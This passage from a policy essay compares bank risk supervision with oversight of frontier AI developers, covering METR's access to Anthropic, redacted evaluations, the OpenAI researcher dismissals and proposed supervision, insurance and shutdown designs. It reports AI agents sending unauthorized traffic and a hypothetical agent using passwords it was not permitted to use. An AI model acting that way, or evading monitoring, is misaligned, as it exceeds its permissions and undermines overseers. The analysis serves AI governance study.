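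The training pauses followed failures that had already happened, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would listen to an officer who had only a forecast, as the CRO with the office loans did. The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had used the model. But the tests came after two months of incidents, and OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, having begun rolling out the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. A developer without another new model to sell might have gone ahead with the release.

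OpenAI also kept control of the restart, saying it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could not lift its own growth cap.

### Investors, customers, insurers and lenders

Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration statement for selling shares to the public in the United States, and in early November it planned to list later that month. American law lets investors sue if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Once a company is listed, its later statements carry similar legal risks. An AI-lab risk officer can therefore ask the lawyers to compare what the company tells investors with what its safety staff have written.

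The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report differed in a way that lawyers might ask about. The public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. Two versions of a safety report can differ in emphasis without misleading anyone, and this report was not a prospectus. At a listed company, though, a risk officer would have a stronger case for making the versions agree.

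This help has limits. A company can satisfy disclosure rules by describing a danger frankly and then taking the risk anyway. Investors might also be delighted to learn that AI was speeding up research more than they had thought. Securities law protects them from being misled about their money, but the officer may be worried about people who own no shares. Listing could make the officer's job harder by adding shareholders who expect steady growth. Its main advantage is that a listed company can't leave the system as easily as the investment banks could have left the SEC's voluntary programme.

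Contracts could make harm to others affect a developer's profits. A hospital could refuse to use a model that no outsider had tested, an insurer could refuse to cover damage caused by AI agents, and a lender could demand repayment if the developer abandoned its safety framework. The developer that expected to gain $70 million from a release dangerous to other people would lose that gain if customers worth $140 million in profit could cancel because of the release and half of them did. The risk officer could then use the sales forecast to argue against the release, much as a bank's CRO uses the capital requirement.

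Customers can also push against a risk officer's position by complaining about safety limits, and those limits can cost the company sales. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sell against Anthropic by advertising looser limits. He says Anthropic keeps the filters because of worrying test results and because it has blocked attempts at misuse.

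Lenders and suppliers may be no more helpful. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power. A developer needs revenue to pay for that much computing, and delaying a release postpones that revenue. A lender might want a safety clause to protect its money, but it might equally want the next model on sale before the payment is due. There is little public evidence that insurers or lenders set safety terms for frontier developers, so for now this source of authority is mostly a possibility.

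### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training process. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes that passage in full. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

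Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

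Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge openly.

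The publication rights were hard to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

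Anthropic again compared the arrangement to bank inspection, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. It acknowledged that the parallel was imperfect, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner has a legal right to the records and can start a process that ends in a binding order, but mostly can't publish findings. METR can publish, but it has only the access Anthropic gave it and can't order anything. A CRO can therefore warn colleagues about what the examiner may do to the bank, while Anthropic's RSO can only warn colleagues at the lab about how customers, lawmakers and the press may react.

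Writing before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges argued that METR was not a meaningful check because Anthropic could revoke its authority, its staff was too small, and it wasn't independent. SE Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In SE Gyges's view, an accounting firm would have to withdraw from an audit in those circumstances.

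Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also criticized the number of evaluators, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expected six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents, and thought the real test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable. He still preferred the arrangement to having none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was much more positive and said he had rarely seen a company volunteer this kind of access.

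Anthropic responds to such doubts by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and report their conclusions. METR's record also weakens the claim that evaluators won't criticize a lab that can revoke their access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the reviewers objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, though it could behave differently when a finding threatens a release worth billions.

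### METR's November reports

On 5 November METR published two larger pieces of work, which McCandlish described as separate from what the embedded team did. From 12 August to 29 October METR studied internal data and held about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The scope of the interviews was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

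METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR team wasn't unanimous and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase and found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year.

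In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

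This would have been valuable support for a risk officer who had privately doubted the public wording, but unlike an MRA, it didn't oblige the company to do anything. McCandlish responded for Anthropic, agreeing with many of METR's conclusions and promising that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's full report of about 100 pages. Under this agreement Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the embedded team's terms allow. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

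McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a strong argument, but the same facts can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing, and nobody outside can tell which reason led to a particular deletion. It also matters that McCandlish was the RSO. An outsider's report is most useful to a risk officer who wants people to read it, and he was explaining why most of its best evidence should stay private.

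A rough calculation shows how much redaction could weaken an officer's argument. Suppose the $70 million release has a flaw that would cost the developer $200 million in lost business if the public learned of it. If an evaluator has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw and always publishes, the expected cost is $100 million, and the developer should hold the release. If the developer can suppress half of such findings, the expected cost falls to $50 million, and the release is profitable again. METR's right to say that something important is missing restores part of the pressure to hold the release, but readers can't react to a redacted paragraph as strongly as to a named flaw.

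The embedded team faces narrower redactions, so the November reports test the older arrangement more than the new one. They also suggest why the power to compel disclosure matters. thezvi recommends that Congress subpoena the full report, because only a public authority could obtain what Anthropic withheld.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly. The two companies had already announced a business partnership in December 2025, and they have a joint business group. Each plans to put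 at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years.

In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that standard poorly because it earns money from a joint business with Anthropic, even if the sum is small beside its total revenue. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled. It has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it gives METR broader access and publication rights than its other partners.

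Oversight can work even when the inspected company pays for it. National banks fund the OCC through fees, but a bank can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding, whereas Anthropic can decide not to renew an evaluator's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that if evaluators refuse developers' money, someone else has to pay for the work, and he saw no viable business model for it yet (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Evaluators also have to know what to measure, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes many open questions about the field's science and independence.

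### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Their pledges included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". According to CNBC, critics compared letting the industry write its own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

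An AI-lab risk officer can still use the accord to press for an outside auditor, because a chief executive who has promised the president one will find it awkward to refuse. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. But each company can choose its evaluator and set the terms. A developer that hired a friendly firm, gave it a narrow question and kept the answer private might reasonably claim to have complied. The accord also does much less to help a risk officer get the evaluator's advice followed.

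### Staff who report, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can make a risk officer's warning harder to dismiss, because a developer needs their skills and they know what happened. Amodei's September essay came after the July letter and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about where the technology was heading. The timing suggests that staff pressure helped prompt the essay, but the Hugging Face hack and political attention could also explain it.

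Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research when OpenAI let them examine its internal records. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

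Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three fired researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said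 it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. METR declined to comment on the firings.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has published no details of the violations, and may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers have a reason to prefer an explanation that flatters them, but Korbak's account of his role is specific and fits what is known about the investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against someone who has become inconvenient.

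The effect on other staff may not depend on the answer. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the three researchers feared OpenAI's statements had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain which documents matter, and a careful employee may now ask a lawyer before answering. Some caution is unavoidable because a company has to protect its secrets, but the evaluator would need a written rule about what staff may say, agreed before any dispute.

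The researchers had already lost their jobs when they sent their letter to OpenAI's board members and its Safety and Security Committee. California's whistleblower law might have helped them if they had reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. METR is none of these, so a safety employee who reports such a risk to an outside evaluator like METR may have less legal protection than one who reports it to the state.

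## Which parts of bank supervision AI oversight bodies could recreate

Nobody has yet supervised an AI developer the way the OCC supervises a national bank, so the proposals for doing so are untested. For a risk officer at an AI lab, the main difference between them is what an outsider could do after the officer objects to a release.

### Four designs

Wills's proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* is the closest to bank supervision. A law would forbid companies to train models using more than a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. In the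 full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve the aim. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting without a law. Developers would first publish who holds which powers inside the company. They would then sign a contract that places a supervisory team in each company, with the same access as an employee. A shared fund would pay for the team. The team would have the authority to stop a company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment. The paper lists fifty older safeguards,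 from football referees to the two keys of a missile silo, as illustrations, without claiming that they would transfer to AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts a single government regulator. He proposes that a public commission license several competing private certifiers. Developers could voluntarily sign up with a certifier, which would audit them once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

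*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the international capital rules written after 2008, to models that developers use internally. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that build up across many firms at once. Developers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing point, and their riskiest models would face the tightest controls. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and admits that the American agencies he has in mind can't currently compel anyone to report.

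| Design | How a developer comes under it | What the risk officer could tell the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | Legal condition of training large models | "The supervisor may delay this" |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Contract | "The supervisor can halt this" |
| Ball | Voluntary certification | "We could lose our protection from lawsuits" |
| Mehta | Voluntary pilot, perhaps law later | "This model needs more testing before we give it more access" |

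### Starting by contract

Bank supervision in New York also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, which settled payments between banks, examined member banks when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this history, from Gorton's 1985 work on clearing houses, to argue that AI developers could start by agreement too, with legislation following later.

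The precedent is encouraging, but the banks had advantages that developers lack. A run on one bank could spread to its neighbours, so members had a selfish reason to examine each other. They could also expel a bank from the daily settlement. When an AI model does harm, the victims are mostly not other developers. However, a disaster at one company could still bring harsh legislation for all of them, which gives careful developers some reason to worry about careless ones.

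Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to enforce the contract by making supervision a condition of doing business with them. A developer that lost its cloud provider would be in similar trouble to an expelled bank. But some of the largest cloud providers also build frontier models or own shares in developers, and may not want to punish them.

Antitrust law could also be an obstacle. Ball points out that competitors who share safety information risk breaking it, and wants a third party to pass the information between them. An agreement among competitors to hold back products, or to cut a rival off from computing power, would probably attract at least as much suspicion. A statute could exempt such agreements.

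The clearing house also examined banks when rumours were already spreading, but a risk officer needs help earlier, when the danger is only an estimate in a memo.

### Access to the company

Continuous access helps the officer even if the outsider never finds anything wrong, because an executive who overrules an objection knows that someone else may read it. A contract can supply this access, as METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows. A statute would also prevent the developer from ending the access when it became awkward. Under Wills's design, officials would also learn about unannounced gains in capability and models that the developer uses internally. California may require some of this access. An executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 asked experts whether the state should require developers to host outside verifiers on site, according to TheWrap's *California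 Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

Access is less useful to people who don't know what to look for. Some OpenAI engineers saw unauthorized traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If insiders needed two months, a visiting team might need longer. Bank examiners start with a balance sheet that has to add up, but Mehta notes that AI capability has no such accounting identity.

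The examiners would therefore have to be very good, and good AI researchers are expensive. Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract talented people anyway. That could be enough to recruit a small team, but keeping its members will be harder once they have learned to examine a developer and one offers them much more money.

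A supervisor who knows every developer's secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. Mehta would keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), user data and commercially sensitive internals out of the reports, but Wills expects supervisors to need sensitive technical details. Supervisors could read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. This would protect the secrets better but leave the developer in control of the computers and the logs.

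### The officer's appointment and dismissal

The designers have thought much more about models than about the person who has to object to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bar a developer from dismissing the outsider who holds the stop authority. They also ask that the pay and promotion of employees who challenge a decision not depend on the decision going through, and that only the supervisor see those employees' names. Anonymity may protect a junior engineer, but it doesn't protect the risk officer, because objecting is the risk officer's job and colleagues will guess at once who did it.

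Two rules from banking would help more. In Britain, a bank needs regulators' approval to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO), and under the Basel principles, a bank should discuss a CRO's removal with its supervisor.

Notice of dismissal is easy to write into a contract. The developer could promise to tell the supervisor 30 days before removing the officer, give its reasons in writing and let the officer talk to the supervisor alone. This wouldn't have saved Michael Roseman's job at MF Global, because the board could still have replaced him. But the firm removed him around the time the board was due to review the bond limit he had warned about, and an outsider with 30 days' notice could have asked why.

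Approval of the appointment is harder to copy than notice. A private body could have a contractual veto, but only a statute would stop the developer from rewriting the contract when it disliked a decision. A bank supervisor can compare a candidate with the CROs of many similar banks. Very few people have led risk management at a frontier developer, so an AI supervisor would have little basis for refusing a candidate and might decide on political grounds or favor people who are good at paperwork. Colleagues might also come to see an approved officer as the government's representative. Notice carries fewer of these risks and looks like the better place to start.

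### Findings with deadlines

A supervisory finding helps a CRO because it turns a difference of opinion into a task with a deadline. The contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would do something similar. A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step, so the officer wouldn't have to win the argument to get an answer.

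They would also have the developer record each important decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. If someone overrode a serious warning, the record would name that person. The supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. The developer could keep the contents secret if it stated why and for how long, but could never hide that a record existed. A developer could adopt most of this on its own.

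Deciding what a finding should say is a bigger problem, because American examiners can appeal to generally accepted standards of prudent banking and AI has few equivalents. The experts Newsom consulted recommended in November 2026 that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report. The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature acts.

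Deadlines would also have to be shorter than a bank's. Ball's yearly audit would happen about as often as a small bank's examination, but a developer can release several models in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build, how long its independent review took, and a rule about what reviewers must finish before the next big step. They call unresolved findings that a developer carries forward "review debt".

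Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and one team needs six months to review each. When the fourth model is ready, a year after the first, the team has just finished reviewing the second. A risk officer could use these figures to argue for waiting, or for hiring a second team, without proving that the new model is dangerous. The figures can mislead, though, because a long review can still be a poor one, and a developer that keeps its own clocks can start them late. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such gaming, and would have a supervisor keep the clocks as soon as one existed.

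### Sanctions that grow

The supervisor Wills describes could escalate much as a bank examiner does, from informal guidance through required changes and delays to the loss of a licence. A contract can provide for the milder measures, such as questions, warnings and a temporary halt, and for expulsion as the last step. But it can't give a supervisor the power to ban an executive from the industry or fine a company that never signed it.

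Ball's design has fewer levels of sanction, and the most severe one cannot target a single developer. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this, because it gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier. But suppose one certifier covers five large developers and one of them causes serious harm. The commission would have to expose the other four to lawsuits to revoke the licence, and might decide not to, as the nineteenth-century OCC sometimes declined to close banks.

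A certifier's power to drop a single developer would be more useful to the officer from day to day. If certification spared a developer $500 million in expected lawsuits, a 15 percent chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $75 million, more than the $70 million that the developer in the earlier example expected to gain from its release. California's current version offers developers much less protection. SB 813, signed in September 2026, lets them use state-designated verifiers voluntarily and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If that protection saved the developer only $50 million, the developer would still expect to gain more from the release, even if it were certain to lose the protection.

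Ball's protection could also weaken the risk officer's position. Certified developers would mostly be free from the threat of lawsuits by victims of misused models, so the officer could no longer rely on that threat when arguing for caution. Unless the certifier is strict, its requirements would be a weaker argument. Ball keeps two exceptions that would help. A developer loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, so an executive who ignored a written warning could expose it to large damages. The protection also never covers harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Hugging Face attack.

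The more an official can do on judgment alone, the more room there is for bias. Wills accepts that discretion is in tension with the rule of law and leaves companies unsure how to comply. Mehta worries about worse abuses, in which a government uses safety reports to spy on what developers can do, demands secret ways into their models, or punishes companies that have fallen out of political favour. His remedies include legal limits on the use of the reports, court review, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require published reasons, a fast appeal, and a record of the supervisor's decisions, including decisions not to act. These safeguards also matter to the risk officer, because executives who think the supervisor is political can dismiss any warning that the supervisor shares.

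### Who pays

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no money from developers for its assessments, so this pressure must come largely from wanting to be invited back, and independent funding would not remove it.

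A levy is still worth having, because the oversight body shouldn't lose income for agreeing with the risk officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that no contributor supply more than 20 percent of the independent body's money, and that contributors commit two years of funding before it publishes its first judgment. The body would then need at least five contributors, and could lose no more than a fifth of its income if one left. Because there are few frontier developers, they also propose that large investors pay. A contributor could still leave under a contract, but a statutory levy, like the fees that national banks pay the OCC, would prevent that.

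California's experts recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to AI developers, so that no developer could choose a friendly one. They also proposed a surcharge on audit fees, but it would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than the auditors.

The money an examiner could earn in their next job can also influence them. California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, bars an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a cooling-off period before a supervisor's staff can join a developer. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion who come from the industry. All of these rules reduce capture, but the people they exclude are often the ones who know where a developer's problems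 are likely to be.

### A charge that rises with risk

Mehta comes closest to rebuilding the capital requirement. He scores how much damage a misbehaving model could do as

score = C × A × R,

where C is the computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry.

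In his worked example, a developer uses an agent internally for research. Training the agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best estimates of A and R are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the official scoring it uses the top of the plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. A risk officer who wants the company to be more open could point out that secrecy put the agent in a stricter tier.

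Mehta also counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access.

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside testers | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
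| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 credited hours, so the developer is 412 short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to qualify, while fully independent testers with full access would need 412, which gives the developer a practical reason to let outsiders test the agent. The agent also falls below Mehta's minimum for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Until independent testers have done more work, the developer can't give the agent more users or tools, and the agent loses the ability to change software that other systems use.

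Mehta chose all these thresholds and weights for illustration. They impose delays and restrictions, whose cost the officer can estimate in dollars. If wider use of the agent would be worth $2 million a week, an eight-week freeze would cost $16 million, and the head of research may prefer to give the agent fewer permissions from the start.

The score has a flaw that could matter a great deal in a race between developers. A measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so it falls from 0.70 to 0.35 if a competitor builds an agent twice as autonomous. The first agent's score then halves, although the agent is as dangerous as before. Mehta thinks this shifting scale suits a system that monitors the whole industry, and he would also tighten the rules for everyone when capabilities surge. But his measure of a surge depends partly on the same scores and would miss some of the increase, so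 a fixed scale would be safer.

Developers would also try to game the numbers, as banks have done with risk weights. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of the developer's figures alongside the standard ones, and outside audits. He accepts that his metrics could give false assurance, since they are estimates built on other estimates.

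A developer could calculate these scores voluntarily, but accepting costly restrictions alone would give its competitors an advantage, so binding limits probably need a statute or a contract that most of the industry has signed. Even then, hours of testing would not cover losses when things go wrong, as bank capital does.

### Insurance, reserves and a shared fund

Compulsory liability insurance could supply the money, and the premium would give the risk officer a price to quote. To set the premium, an insurer needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the damage is. Suppose a model that earns $70 million a year could cause $80 billion of damage. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, a fair premium is $80 million, which is more than the model earns, so the developer should withdraw it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the premium is $800,000, which is small compared with the model's earnings.

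The insurer can't learn from experience which figure is right. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent likely at the higher risk and 99.99 percent likely at the lower one, so a clean record is almost no evidence either way. The models will also have changed several times in that time. Car insurers don't have this problem, because they see thousands of accidents every year in cars much like last year's.

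An insurer also relies on its customers not all claiming at once. Mehta warns that a technique for getting around one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. A single flaw could produce claims against the whole industry in the same week.

American insurers have retreated from uncertain liability before. Ball describes a panic in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft, sports equipment and many other products couldn't afford cover or couldn't get it at all. He blames the unpredictability of the courts. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance and nobody would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but it would depend on the insurers' appetite for risk and not on the officer's evidence.

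An oversight body could require a developer to hold reserves, which is money set aside that it can't use for anything else. This doesn't depend on finding a willing insurer. Reserves make it more likely that victims get paid, but they don't by themselves make shareholders responsible for more than the company is worth. In the earlier example of a $50 billion developer that causes $80 billion of damage, a $5 billion reserve would come out of the $50 billion, so victims would still be short $30 billion.

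A reserve that grew with the risk would help the officer more. If a dangerous release required another $2 billion in reserve, and tying up that money cost 6 percent a year, the release would cost $120 million a year, the same as the capital add-on in the bank example. The reserve would still need a supervisor to judge how dangerous the release was.

Developers could instead set up a shared fund to cover damage that any of them causes. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers. In an AI version, each developer would have a financial reason to check whether its competitors listened to their risk officers, much as members of the New York clearing house had reason to inspect each other's books. But if five developers put in $4 billion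 each, the $20 billion would cover only a quarter of an $80 billion disaster. A flaw they all shared could also ruin the contributors just when they had to pay in more.

If the government promised to cover losses beyond what an industry compensation fund could pay, it would recreate deposit insurance, including the temptation for developers to take risks at someone else's expense. The promise would also give officials a strong reason to supervise. Developers could set up the fund by contract, but only a statute could commit public money to it or force a reckless developer to join. None of these arrangements could compensate people who had died.

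### The power to stop

A bank supervisor seldom has to block an individual loan in advance, because a bad loan usually loses money over months or years and the bank may be able to sell it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and an AI agent can do damage in minutes. The authority to stop an activity therefore matters more to an AI lab's risk officer than to a bank's, and bank supervision offers less guidance on how to set it up.

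Under the contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, the supervisor could impose a short emergency halt, but only the independent body could extend it. The body they outline isn't suited to that decision. It would have five to seven members from fields such as safety research, public health, investment and law, and would judge whether companies had properly explained who controls what. They describe it as "not a regulator, not an evaluator of models". It would need technical staff or help from another organization to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

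California's experts recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. That standard suits an agent that is already attacking something, but it would rarely help a risk officer who has worrying test results two weeks before a launch. The power to delay in Wills's design would be more useful to that officer.

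A shutdown order also works only if the developer can carry it out. CalMatters reports that the experts would require developers of large systems to show they can shut down a model in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their own plan also assumes that containment, monitoring and shutdown work.

The most common objection to any halt is that competitors, especially in China, will carry on. Ball thinks a single bad court ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month, and that every month matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring the halts into force only after a set number of developers had signed. This protects whoever signs first, but the risk officer has no halt to rely on until enough competitors agree. Mehta thinks common minimum rules in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to discourage developers from moving.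 That may be true of developers who want to sell in those markets, but it is less reassuring about a government that is building models for its own use.

The objection is weaker for releases than for training. A developer that delays a release can keep improving the model and using it internally, so it loses sales but not necessarily its lead. The delay reduces the public's risk from misuse by customers, but not from the developer's own use.

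### One release under three regimes

Suppose a developer plans to launch an agent in two weeks and expects to gain $70 million from it. In 6 of 300 simulated tasks, the agent used passwords it had no permission to use. The risk officer estimates the expected harm to other people at $200 million and wants eight weeks to fix the problem, which would cost the developer $15 million in delayed sales and extra work.

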